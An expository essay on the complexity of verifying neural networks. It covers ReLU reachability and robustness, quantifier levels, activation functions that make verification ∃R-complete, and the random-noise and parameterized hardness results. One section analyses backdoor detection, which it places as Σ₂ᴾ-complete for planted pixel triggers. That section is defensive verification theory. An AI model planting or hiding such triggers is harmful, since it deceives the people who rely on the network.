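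The classical fast methods don't provide this. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, and Karmarkar did the same in 1984 with an interior-point method. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method may perform more operations when the numbers take more bits to write down. Interior-point methods approach the best solution and typically need an extra rounding step to find it exactly. Two ways of solving 3x = 1 show a similar difference. Dividing takes one operation, while repeatedly halving an interval that contains x gives one more binary digit each time, and the digits of 1/3 never end. For fractions, a bound on their length determines when the algorithm is close enough to round, but an arbitrary real weight has no such bound.

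A strongly polynomial algorithm meets two conditions. The number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is polynomial in the number of input entries, however long they are, and the intermediate numbers stay reasonably short when the entries are fractions. Smale asked whether linear programming has an algorithm over the real numbers that meets the first condition, as the ninth problem on a 1998 list of challenges for the next century. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* that he posed the question in the BSS model.

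Partial answers already covered some networks. In 1986 Éva Tardos gave a method for solving linear programs with whole-number coefficients in which the number of operations depends on the coefficients that multiply the unknowns, but not on the constants in the inequalities. If every neuron in a ReLU network gets its own unknown, the weights multiply the unknowns and the biases are constants. The method is therefore strongly polynomial for a fixed activation pattern when all the weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the specification also has small coefficients, no matter how many digits the biases have.

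Two popular approaches could not settle the general case. Dadush and colleagues describe families of linear programs on which no interior-point method that follows the usual path to the solution is strongly polynomial. The simplex method moves along edges from corner to corner of the region of solutions. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which a reasonably short route always exists between two corners. Huiberts concludes that the simplex method cannot run in polynomial time if it visits only exact corners, although practical versions do not work that way.

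On the same day, OpenAI also published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among the major results of that week. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the algorithm is deterministic and solves Smale's ninth problem, and that the proof checker Lean has verified key claims in the 58-page paper.

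The November algorithm works for real weights as well as fractions if it is strongly polynomial in the sense that Dadush and colleagues use. They state that any strongly polynomial algorithm gives a polynomial one for real numbers, and their definition in effect requires this. The requirement excludes some programs that are correct for all fractions. For example, a program could test whether a² = 2 and give a wrong answer when it is. No fraction has a square of 2, so no fraction would trigger the error. A proof of correctness that uses only the rules of arithmetic and order rules out such errors, because those rules hold for both fractions and real numbers.

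The converse fails, because a method can take few steps on real numbers and still produce fractions of exponential length. Even Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, has to be implemented with some care to avoid this.

With the new algorithm, the activation pattern alone is enough to confirm that a real-weighted ReLU network has a counterexample. If the network has only identity neurons, no pattern is needed and reachability is in P_ℝ. Reachability is also in P_ℝ if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, which extends Sälzer and Lange's result from fractions to real numbers. With ten ReLU neurons, for example, the machine solves at most 1,024 linear programs, and the number of steps for each doesn't depend on the digits of the weights. For fractional weights, the complexity class doesn't change, since Khachiyan had already shown that linear programming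 is in P.

Yes answers for real-weighted ReLU networks had certificates made of bits long before November 2026, so the existence of such certificates did not depend on Smale's problem. If the allowed inputs lie within fixed bounds, a linear program that has a solution has one at a corner, where some of the inequalities hold with equality and determine the point. The certificate can list these inequalities along with the activation pattern. The machine then finds the corner by Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n unknowns, and checks the other inequalities. For a strict condition such as N(x) > 1, one adds an unknown t with N(x) ≥ 1 + t and t ≤ 1, and the certificate describes a corner where t is positive.

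Reachability for ReLU networks with real weights therefore never needs real numbers in the witness, because bits are enough. The problem could be NP_ℝ-complete only if bits could replace real numbers as witnesses for every problem in NP_ℝ, including deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

### Can a real number contain too much?

A common objection to BSS machines is that a single real constant can store unlimited information in its binary digits. The machine can read the digits of a number between 0 and 1 by repeatedly doubling it. After each doubling, if the result is at least 1, the machine records a 1 and subtracts 1. Otherwise it records a 0. For 0.625, the doublings give 1.25, then 0.5, then 1, so the digits are 1, 0, 1.

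Let c be the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program in some fixed list stops, and 0 if it runs forever. No algorithm can compute these digits in general, but a BSS machine with c as a built-in constant can read the nth digit in time proportional to n. If the input is a string of n ones, the machine therefore solves an undecidable problem in polynomial time.

*Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) cites a 1994 result by Pascal Koiran that arbitrary real constants give such machines at least the power of P/poly. This class contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it is given an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag found the same effect in recurrent neural networks, whose neurons can feed their outputs back into earlier neurons. With fractional weights, these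 networks can compute what ordinary computers can. With real weights, the problems they can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in P/poly.

The objection does not apply to ∃R, which allows no such constants. A witness could happen to equal c, but the machine accepts if any witness passes its checks, so a number with the wrong digits would work just as well unless the program could detect the error. Canny's theorem that ∃R lies in PSPACE confirms that ∃R contains no undecidable problems. The objection also does not apply to the method for ReLU networks with real weights, because the same program, with no special constants, has to work for all weights. Any answers hidden in the weights would be part of the input rather than the algorithm.

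The objection does cast doubt on whether arbitrary real weights describe networks that people can build. A computer file has finitely many bits, so each weight in it is a fraction. In the common 32-bit format, √2 becomes 11,863,283/8,388,608, which is slightly too small. With this value for w, the example network no longer reaches an output of √2, and the answer changes from yes to no. Rounding the threshold t to the same fraction changes it back. An exact verifier has to use the numbers as they are stored in the file. Rounding during the network's own calculations complicates verification further.

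## Why does verifying a ReLU network stay within NP and co-NP?

For ReLU networks, reachability is NP-complete and checking safety is co-NP-complete, even though a counterexample is a list of real numbers with no obvious limit on their number of digits. Reachability is NP-hard because ReLU neurons can encode logical formulas. The membership proof also shows which other properties of a network are equally hard to check and which are harder.

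### A certificate for every counterexample

Suppose someone claims that an allowed input leads into an unsafe region. As a certificate, they give the activation pattern. The checker then introduces an unknown for every input and every neuron's output and writes down these conditions:

- all the inequalities in In(x) and Out(y),
- z ≥ 0 and y = z for each neuron that is on,
- z ≤ 0 and y = 0 for each neuron that is off.

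Here z is the neuron's weighted sum and y is its output. The weights are known constants, so z is a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs. The whole system is therefore a linear program, which the checker can solve in polynomial time. Any solution contains an input that reaches the region. Conversely, if some input reaches the region, running the network on it produces an activation pattern whose system has a solution. So reachability is in NP.

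For the digit classifier with 784 pixels, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, the linear program has 894 unknowns. The certificate consists of 100 bits and a wrong digit that scores at least as high as the right one. Without the certificate, a simple search would have to solve up to 9·2¹⁰⁰ linear programs.

The same certificate shows that a network is unsafe, so the safety question is in co-NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives the argument for all piecewise linear activation functions. The certificate then consists of the linear piece each neuron uses and the output condition that fails. Negating that condition can produce a strict inequality, but linear programs with strict inequalities can also be solved in polynomial time.

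An earlier proof of membership in NP, by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, used the counterexample as the certificate. The algorithm guesses an input, runs the network and checks the output. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out that Katz and colleagues had not shown that whenever a counterexample exists, one exists with polynomially many digits. The proof needs this because an NP algorithm cannot guess a number of unlimited length. Without it, the same argument would put reachability for networks with squaring neurons in NP, although that problem is ∃R-complete.

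Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by using the activation pattern as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear conditions remain, and if these have a solution, they have one made of reasonably short fractions. Every unsafe ReLU network therefore has a short counterexample, so the proof also implies that Katz and colleagues were right about the inputs.

### A logical formula made of neurons

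To prove NP-hardness, we can translate 3SAT into reachability. Take the clause "p or not q or r", and give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. A single neuron detects whether the clause is false:

c = ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = ReLU(q − p − r).

If p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, the clause is false and c = 1. For every other choice of zeros and ones, c = 0.

But the inputs can also be fractions. The clauses "p or p or p" and "not p or not p or not p" contradict each other, yet at p = ½ both of their neurons output 0. The network therefore needs two more neurons per variable that reward values of 0 and 1:

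ReLU(½ − p) + ReLU(p − ½) = |p − ½|.

Between 0 and 1, this sum reaches its maximum of ½ only at the two ends. The full network for the example clause is

N(p, q, r) = |p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| − c,

and the question is whether it can output 1.5.

| p, q, r | Sum of the three distances | c | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
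| ½, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sälzer and Lange construct a network that can output n/2 exactly when a formula with n variables and m clauses has a satisfying assignment. For one clause with three variables, the output is 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause is true. For longer formulas, the network subtracts the output of one neuron for each clause. It has 2n + m hidden neurons, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600. Katz and colleagues had earlier tried to exclude fractional inputs, but every input between 0 and 1 passed their test. They repaired that part of their proof in 2021.

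The network has a single hidden layer and a single output, and its specification only bounds each input and output separately. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability remains NP-hard when each ReLU neuron has only one nonzero incoming weight, provided the network may also use identity neurons. It also remains NP-hard when the weights and biases can take only three values, namely zero, any one positive fraction and any one negative fraction. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether a deep network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even when the network has just one input.

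### The order of "there exists" and "for all"

Many properties of networks need more than a single "for all inputs". Sontag's 1985 theorem helps to classify them. It covers sentences about real numbers in which variables can be added, compared and multiplied by fixed fractions, but not multiplied by each other. For any fixed k, deciding such sentences with k alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all" is complete for Σₖᴾ if they start with "there exists" and for Πₖᴾ if they start with "for all". These two classes make up the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, and for k = 1 they are NP and co-NP. A typical Σ₂ᴾ question is whether there is a short object x such that every short object y passes a quick check.

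In September 2026 Wurm used this theorem to classify properties of ReLU networks. Each neuron satisfies one of the two pairs of linear conditions listed above, and joining these either-or statements with "and" describes the whole network. The neurons' outputs are additional variables, but they don't add a block, because the input determines them. One can therefore write either of the following:

∃x ∃y: y lists the neurons' outputs on x, and …

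∀x ∀y: if y lists the neurons' outputs on x, then …

The number of blocks in the property itself therefore gives an upper bound on its complexity. The proof that guesses an activation pattern covers the case with one block.

Quantifying over real numbers doesn't raise the complexity at the higher levels either. In a sentence of the form "there is an x such that for all y …", the suitable values of x form a set with flat sides. There may be exponentially many sides, but the equation of each one has coefficients of polynomial length, so the points where sides meet have short coordinates. If a suitable x exists, a short one does too. This reasoning requires constant weights. If a property also includes "for all weights", unknown weights multiply unknown neuron outputs, and Sontag's theorem no longer applies.

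Several useful properties have only one block and are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. One is robustness, if "close" means that no pixel changes by more than ε. Another is equivalence, which asks whether two networks compute the same function. Monotonicity requires, for example, that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Non-interference requires that the output does not depend on the secret part of an input. If p is the public part and s and s′ are two possible secrets, this means

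∀p, s, s′: N(p, s) = N(p, s′).

A program that checks equivalence can also check non-interference if it is given two networks built to take (p, s, s′) as input, one ignoring s′ and the other ignoring s.

Wurm proves hardness for the last three properties with a single construction, which turns a logical formula into a ReLU network g with outputs between 0 and 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, g is zero everywhere. Otherwise, it takes both values 0 and 1. Checking whether g is equivalent to the zero network therefore decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking non-interference with all of g's inputs secret also decides this, because non-interference then means that g is constant. For monotonicity, the proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 and uses ReLU(g(x) − t), which falls as t rises unless g(x) is zero.

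A trained network will rarely satisfy non-interference exactly, so Wurm proposes a version with a tolerance and places it one level higher, in Π₂ᴾ. This version has a second quantifier block because it requires every output from one group of inputs to be close to some output from another group. Requiring N(p, s) and N(p, s′) to differ by at most δ for all p, s and s′ also allows a tolerance, but it needs only one block, so the problem stays in co-NP.

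Backdoor detection does need two quantifier blocks. A backdoored network behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, and then always outputs the attacker's chosen class. The question is whether some setting of the patch forces this class for all allowed images. A 3 by 3 pixel patch with 256 grey levels allows 256⁹ possible triggers, about 4.7·10²¹, and checking even one of them is a co-NP question. Wurm proves that the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the pixel values come from a finite list. A polynomial-time algorithm that can call a robustness verifier therefore can't decide it, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Wurm calls backdoor detection provably harder than robustness certification, but the proof depends on the hierarchy not collapsing.

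The hardness proof no longer works if the pixels can take any real value. In Wurm's network, an input counts towards "p" only above ½ and towards "not p" only below ½. At exactly ½, neither counts as true, so even the clause "p or not p or p" fails. A search over real values would report ½ as a trigger, although neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. Wurm suggests that this may be why some detection programs, which treat pixels as continuous, find triggers that nobody planted. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but whether it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard is open.

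| Property of a ReLU network | Blocks | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Some allowed input reaches a region | ∃ | NP-complete |
| Robustness, equivalence, monotonicity, non-interference | ∀ | co-NP-complete |
| Some trigger from a finite list forces a class | ∃∀ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Some trigger with real values forces a class | ∃∀ | in Σ₂ᴾ, hardness open |
| Every allowed input has a close neighbour in another class | ∀∃ | in Π₂ᴾ, hardness open |

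### Does Euclidean distance change the class?

Robustness remains a linear problem if distance means the largest change to any pixel or the sum of all the changes. Euclidean distance gives a quadratic condition instead:

(x₁ − c₁)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)² ≤ ε².

In 2024 Wurm noted that the proof of membership in co-NP fails for this condition, and wrote that other distances cross the presumably large gap between NP and ∃R. But the paper proves only that Euclidean robustness is at least as hard as robustness with the linear distances, not that it is ∃R-hard.

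Euclidean robustness stays in co-NP. For a given activation pattern and rival class, the misclassified inputs form a region with flat sides, and robustness fails there exactly when the region's nearest point to c is at most ε away. Finding this point is a convex quadratic program, which means minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions. Unless the nearest point is c itself, it lies on one or more sides, at the foot of the perpendicular from c to the flat surface where those sides meet. Linear equations determine this point, so its coordinates are short fractions and it can serve as the certificate that robustness fails.

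For example, let N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), let c be (0, 0), and call an output of 1 or more unsafe. If both neurons are on, the unsafe inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the nearest one is (½, ½), at a squared distance of ½ from c. If only one neuron is on, the nearest unsafe input is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is farther away. The distance √½ is irrational, but the checker only has to compare ½ with ε². The network is robust for ε = 0.7, since 0.7² = 0.49 is less than ½, but not for ε = 0.71, since 0.71² = 0.5041 is greater than ½.

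With strict inequalities, the nearest point may lie on a boundary that is not part of the unsafe region. If that point is closer than ε and the region is not empty, which a linear program can check, then some unsafe inputs near it are also closer than ε. If its distance is exactly ε, it is the only candidate, and the checker tests whether it satisfies the strict inequalities.

Euclidean robustness is also co-NP-hard. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower values to 0 and reduces higher values to 1. If we apply it to each input of the 3SAT network, the network produces the same set of outputs on a ball containing all the 0/1 assignments as it does on the original box. Adding a second output with the constant value n/2 then turns reachability into a question of which output is higher. Euclidean robustness is therefore co-NP-complete, like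 the linear versions.

This argument depends on measuring distance with squares. If the distance uses cubes instead, the point nearest to (0, 0) with x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1 satisfies x₂ = √2·x₁, so its coordinates are irrational. With more inputs, checking whether such a point is close enough can require comparing a sum of many square roots with a bound, a problem not known to be in NP. The membership proof is therefore incomplete for cubes, but this is not evidence of ∃R-hardness.

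Another property, inversion resistance, avoids the difficulty with cubes. It concerns whether someone can work out a network's input from its output. Wurm's version asks whether all allowed inputs that lead to a given output region lie within δ of each other. In 2026 Wurm proved this question co-NP-complete for Euclidean distance and for every other fixed whole-number exponent. A counterexample is a pair of such inputs more than δ apart, so we look for the largest distance rather than the smallest. Once we fix the activation patterns, the distance either grows without limit or is largest at a corner, where the coordinates are short fractions whatever the exponent. The smallest distance, however, can occur in the middle of a side, where the coordinates depend on the exponent.

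Wurm also explains that a quadratic condition on the inputs complicates verification less than squaring neurons do, because the condition occurs only once, outside the network, while squaring neurons can feed into each other and build up polynomials of very high degree.

### Does random noise make verification easy?

The 3SAT networks have carefully chosen weights, but exact verification can remain hard even after a little random noise is added. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves the noise theorem mentioned earlier, in which an adversary chooses a network and Gaussian noise then changes each weight and bias independently. The noisy values are rounded to fractions of limited length. No exact verifier is then fast on average for every original network, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms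 can solve with a small probability of error. This holds even at a noise level of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer and original weights between −1 and 1.

The proof is difficult because noise in thousands of weights can add up and change the answer. In the 3SAT network above, one false clause changes the output by only 1, however large the network is. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. Soltanalian's network uses four ReLU neurons per clause, and each satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output. With 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 in the other case. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 1,900, which leaves a margin of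 100 on each side. Noise at this level shifts the output by at most about 54 on average, according to Soltanalian's bounds.

Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for m = 64. Soltanalian also compared networks made of up to 128 copies of a small block. When every copy contributed to the margin, the noise level at which the proof's guarantee held half the time stayed near 0.0011. When only one copy contributed, that noise level fell to 0.0000085.

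The theorem still concerns networks that an adversary has designed, and noise might help a particular verifier on particular networks.

### Few inputs and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A network with few inputs has far fewer possible activation patterns than the 2ⁿ on/off combinations of its n neurons. If the network has d inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, and the n boundaries cut the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. For 1,000 neurons and three inputs, there are at most 167 million regions, and a verifier can solve a linear program for each one. But with ten inputs, the limit is already about 2.7·10²³.

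An algorithm whose exponent did not depend on the number of inputs, d, would be better. Its running time would be f(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the instance and c is a constant. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to d. A fixed-parameter algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in W[1], which most researchers think is impossible. With more hidden layers, the problem is hard for higher classes of the same kind.

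The proof starts from the problem of finding k vertices in a graph, one of each of k colours, that are all connected to each other. It constructs a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. The 3SAT network above would not work here because it needs an input for every variable.

Froese and colleagues also state that, for a fixed number of layers, any algorithm needs time n^Ω(d), so its exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. Going through the regions one by one would then be essentially optimal. They give a similar lower bound, n^Ω(ℓ), for networks with ℓ layers and a fixed number of inputs.

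These running-time bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. Anthropic's models refuted it independently of OpenAI's, as Самойлова reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026). The theorem OpenAI verified in Lean has a slightly weaker time bound than the one in its manuscript, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but Popular AI notes that either bound is enough. Computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

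The lower bounds relied on proof by contradiction. A verification algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than d would give a faster algorithm for the graph problem, and in turn a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT. Such an algorithm now exists, so there is no contradiction, and we again don't know whether searching all the regions is close to optimal. The same has happened to many other results. According to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), Fedor Fomin, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said it would become obsolete.

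The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, because they are proved by reductions. The hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, so refuting it removes one reason to believe this, but it doesn't prove that such algorithms exist. Soltanalian's theorem is also unaffected, because it assumes only that NP is not contained in BPP.

The refutation also doesn't provide a faster verifier. The reductions turn logical formulas into networks, and using the new algorithm for verification would require a translation from networks to formulas. To beat nᵈ, that translation would have to produce a formula with only about d·log n variables, and no such translation is known. Even for 3SAT, the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it is just an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses,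 a number with more than 39,000 digits.

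## Which activation functions make verification as hard as solving polynomial systems?

A ReLU network becomes linear once we know which neurons are on, but a neuron that squares its sum has no linear pieces. Squaring neurons make verification as hard as solving polynomial systems because together they can multiply, and a network that can add and multiply can express any system of polynomial equations. Irrational witnesses alone don't make the problem hard. A single squaring neuron with a required output of 2 has only the witnesses √2 and −√2, but both have short exact descriptions.

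*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) classifies the reachability problem by activation function. It considers networks with rational weights that may also contain identity neurons, and specifications that are linear inequalities.

| Activation function | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Linear, such as the identity | in P |
| Piecewise linear but not linear, such as ReLU or a step function | NP-complete |
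| Any non-linear polynomial | ∃R-complete |
| Equal to a non-linear polynomial on some interval | ∃R-hard |
| Any non-linear function that is continuous on some interval | at least NP-hard |

Safety is the complement of reachability, so it is ∀R-complete for non-linear polynomials. The last row includes the sigmoid. Wurm also proves ∃R-hardness for the exponential function and a few related functions, but it is unclear whether any algorithm can decide reachability for these.

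Verification can be just as hard with an activation function that is curved on only part of its domain as with a polynomial. The squared ReLU, ReLU(z)², is zero for negative inputs and a parabola for positive ones. Since z² = ReLU(z)² + ReLU(−z)², two such neurons can replace a squaring neuron, and reachability is again ∃R-complete.

### From neurons to constraints

Wurm's proof translates networks into constraint satisfaction problems. An instance of such a problem applies relations from a fixed list to variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every constraint. Here the variables are real numbers and the relations are x ≤ y, x + y = z, x = 1 and y = f(x), where f is the activation function. Without y = f(x), this is linear programming.

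Turning a network into constraints works as it did for ETR, with variables for the neurons' sums and outputs. Turning constraints into a network needs only one hidden layer. Every variable becomes an input, and the linear constraints go into the input specification. For each constraint y = f(x), the network sends x through a neuron with activation f and y through an identity neuron, and the output specification requires the two results to be equal.

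Results about constraints therefore apply to networks. One result, by Bodirsky, Jonsson and von Oertzen, separates the first two rows of the table. They call a relation essentially convex if the line segment between any two of its points contains only finitely many points outside the relation. If all the relations are semilinear, the problem is in P when they are all essentially convex and NP-complete otherwise. The graph of the identity is essentially convex because it is a line. The graph of ReLU is not, because it contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but no other point on the segment between them.

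For other non-linear functions, Wurm rescales f and forms

f(x) + f(1 − x) − f(0) − f(1).

This expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but not at x = ½, so its graph isn't essentially convex either. For f(x) = x², the expression equals −2x(1 − x). Requiring it to be zero forces x to be 0 or 1, so a network can encode a logical formula even without on/off switches.

### How curved neurons multiply

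Products follow from squares, as they did for ETR-INV:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Three squaring neurons compute x², y² and (x + y)², and the next layer combines them linearly to get xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Miltzow and Schmiermann (2021), in *On Classifying Continuous Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, use a version with only two squares, xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

The earlier system x + y = 3 and xy = 1 can be encoded by putting the first equation in the input specification and requiring the three-neuron network above to output 1. When x + y = 3, the network outputs (9 − x² − y²)/2, so the verifier has to find inputs with x² + y² = 7. The earlier solution, (3 ± √5)/2, satisfies this. If the first equation were x + y = 1 instead, the condition would be x² + y² = −1, which no real numbers satisfy. Answering the reachability question therefore decides whether the system has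 a real solution.

Products of three or more variables need extra inputs. For xyz = 5, we add an input w and require xy = w and wz = 5. A network with one hidden layer can therefore encode any polynomial system, which proves ∃R-hardness. Reachability is also in ∃R, because the activation y = z² is a polynomial equation.

Other polynomials can produce squares too. For cubes,

z² = ((z + 1)³ − (z − 1)³ − 2)/6.

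For a polynomial f of degree d, the difference f(z + 1) − f(z) has degree d − 1. Taking differences repeatedly reduces f to a polynomial of degree 2, and one more difference gives a linear function that can cancel the unwanted linear term. This takes at most d neurons, which differ only in their biases. The complexity class is therefore the same for degree 2 and degree 50.

Miltzow and Schmiermann show that addition together with almost any single curved equation, polynomial or not, is enough for ∃R-completeness. An activation function that a real RAM with roots can compute qualifies if it is smooth near some rational point where its value, slope and second derivative are all rational and the second derivative is not zero. The S-shaped function z/√(1 + z²), for which Wurm proved only NP-hardness, meets this condition at z = 3/4, where its value is 3/5, its slope is 64/125 and its second derivative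 is −2304/3125. Combined with Wurm's translation, the result therefore makes reachability for this function ∃R-complete. The sigmoid and tanh don't meet the condition directly, because their second derivatives are zero at 0 and their values are irrational at every other rational point.

Wurm also asked whether reachability can stay in NP for a function that is not semilinear. It does for the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. This function has infinitely many steps, so no finite combination of linear inequalities describes it. But y = floor(x) means that y is a whole number with y ≤ x < y + 1, so reachability can be written as a linear program with some whole-number variables, a problem in NP. If the network may also contain squaring neurons, reachability becomes undecidable, because the network can then encode whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

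∃R-completeness poses difficulties beyond those of NP-hardness. Many methods for NP-complete problems search a finite list of candidates, such as activation patterns. Miltzow and Schmiermann point out that either all ∃R-complete problems can be reduced to such a finite search, or none can. To illustrate the lack of good methods, they note that nobody knows the smallest square that can hold eleven unit squares.

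### Does this apply to robustness?

The reduction uses specifications with many equations, whereas a counterexample to robustness only has to satisfy one inequality on the outputs, that some rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. The equation N(x) = 2 requires both N(x) ≥ 2 and N(x) ≤ 2. If only N(x) ≥ 2 has to hold and x may lie between 0 and 2, then x = 2 is a witness and √2 is not needed.

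Verification is easier for networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. The difference between two scores is then a quadratic function, and verification requires finding its largest value on a box. At an input that maximizes this difference, some pixels are at their limits, and the derivatives with respect to the others are zero. These derivatives are linear, so once a certificate lists the pixels at their limits, linear equations determine a maximizing input with short coordinates. Robustness is therefore in co-NP.

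It is also co-NP-hard, by a reduction from the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that at least k edges run between them. Each vertex gets an input between 0 and 1, and each edge gets a neuron that computes (xᵢ − xⱼ)². The sum of these squares reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1, and there it equals the number of edges between the groups. For a triangle, the inputs 1, 0, 0 give 2, while 1, 0, ½ give only 1.5. The network compares this sum with a constant score of k, and the box is centred at ½ in every coordinate.

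A second hidden layer of squaring neurons is enough to make robustness ∀R-complete. Take an instance of ETR-INV, whose variables lie between ½ and 2, and let F be the sum of the terms

(x + y − z)⁴ and (xy − 1)²,

one for each constraint (x = 1 becomes (x − 1)⁴). Two layers of squaring neurons can compute F. The network gives the correct class the score F and a rival class the score 0. If the original input is 5/4 in every coordinate and ε = 3/4, the allowed inputs are exactly those between ½ and 2. F is never negative, so the rival class can catch up only where F = 0, which means that every constraint holds.

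These results depend on which way the curve bends as well as on the number of layers. Miltzow and Schmiermann prove that two kinds of inequality are together enough for ∃R-completeness, one whose boundary curves outwards and one whose boundary curves inwards. They don't know whether the non-convex condition xy ≤ 1 is enough on its own.

### Counting the candidates for the nearest counterexample

A complexity class describes the worst case over a family of networks. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, instead assign a number to an architecture with typical weights. In their setting, a network is robust at an input u if the nearest point on the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores, is more than ε away in Euclidean distance.

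If B(x) is the difference between the two scores and ∇B is its vector of derivatives, the nearest point on a smooth boundary satisfies

B(x) = 0 and x − u = λ∇B(x)

for some number λ. The second equation means that the line from u meets the boundary at a right angle. Other points can satisfy it too, and all of these are called critical points. The Euclidean distance degree is the number of critical points for a typical u, including those with complex coordinates.

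For example, suppose the two scores are x₂ and x₁², so the boundary is a parabola with points (t, t²). The squared distance from u = (0, 1) is t² + (t² − 1)², and its derivative is zero when 2t³ − t = 0. The solutions are t = 0, at distance 1, and t = ±√½, at distance √¾ ≈ 0.866. The network is therefore robust at this input for ε = 0.86 but not for ε = 0.87. For u = (0, −1), the equation is 2t³ + 3t = 0, whose only real solution is t = 0. Each equation has three complex solutions, so the Euclidean distance degree of the parabola is 3.

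Alexandr and colleagues derive a formula for networks with one hidden layer. If the activation is a polynomial of degree d and m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons, the degree for typical weights is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)).

With cubing neurons and m = 3, the number of critical points is 3·(1 + 2 + 4) = 21. With squaring neurons it is 2m. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 100 hidden neurons, squaring gives 200 critical points for each pair of classes, and cubing gives about 3.8·10³⁰. General reachability is ∃R-complete for both, so the number of critical points reveals a difference between these networks that the complexity class does not.

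For networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, the degree is small and Euclidean robustness is in P. Robustness against one rival class means that a quadratic function stays positive on a ball. A classical theorem, the S-lemma, reduces this to a condition on a single unknown number, which a computer can check in polynomial time. Robustness on a box is co-NP-complete for these networks, and for ReLU networks both problems are co-NP-complete. Adding a second layer of squaring neurons raises the degree from 20 to 118,096 when the network has ten inputs and hidden layers at least ten neurons wide.

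A high degree doesn't prove that verification is slow, though. If the rival class occupies a convex region, standard optimisation methods can approach its nearest point without listing the critical points. The degree matters most for homotopy continuation, the method that Alexandr and colleagues use. It deforms a system with known solutions into the one to be solved and follows all the complex solutions along the way, most of which turn out to be irrelevant. In a model of random, infinitely wide networks with n inputs, the expected number of real critical points grows at most like d^(n/2), while the number of complex ones grows like dⁿ.

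The degree can also be lower for special weights. With two inputs and squaring neurons, the boundary is usually an ellipse or hyperbola, for which the degree is 4, but for a circle it is 2. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small network with a penalty that favoured simpler boundaries, which reduced the degree from 4 to 2.

### Products inside modern architectures

Wurm's classification covers neurons that apply a function of one variable to a weighted sum. Many deployed networks also multiply two values that both depend on the input. This matters because, as Wurm explained in 2026, a formula that multiplies two unknowns uses more than addition over the reals, and its natural complexity class is ∃R.

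Gated units are a common example. They compute a·g(b), where a and b are both weighted sums. In SwiGLU, which many large language models use, g(b) = b/(1 + e^(−b)). This contains an exponential, but g(b) − g(−b) = b, so

a·g(b) − a·g(−b) = a·b.

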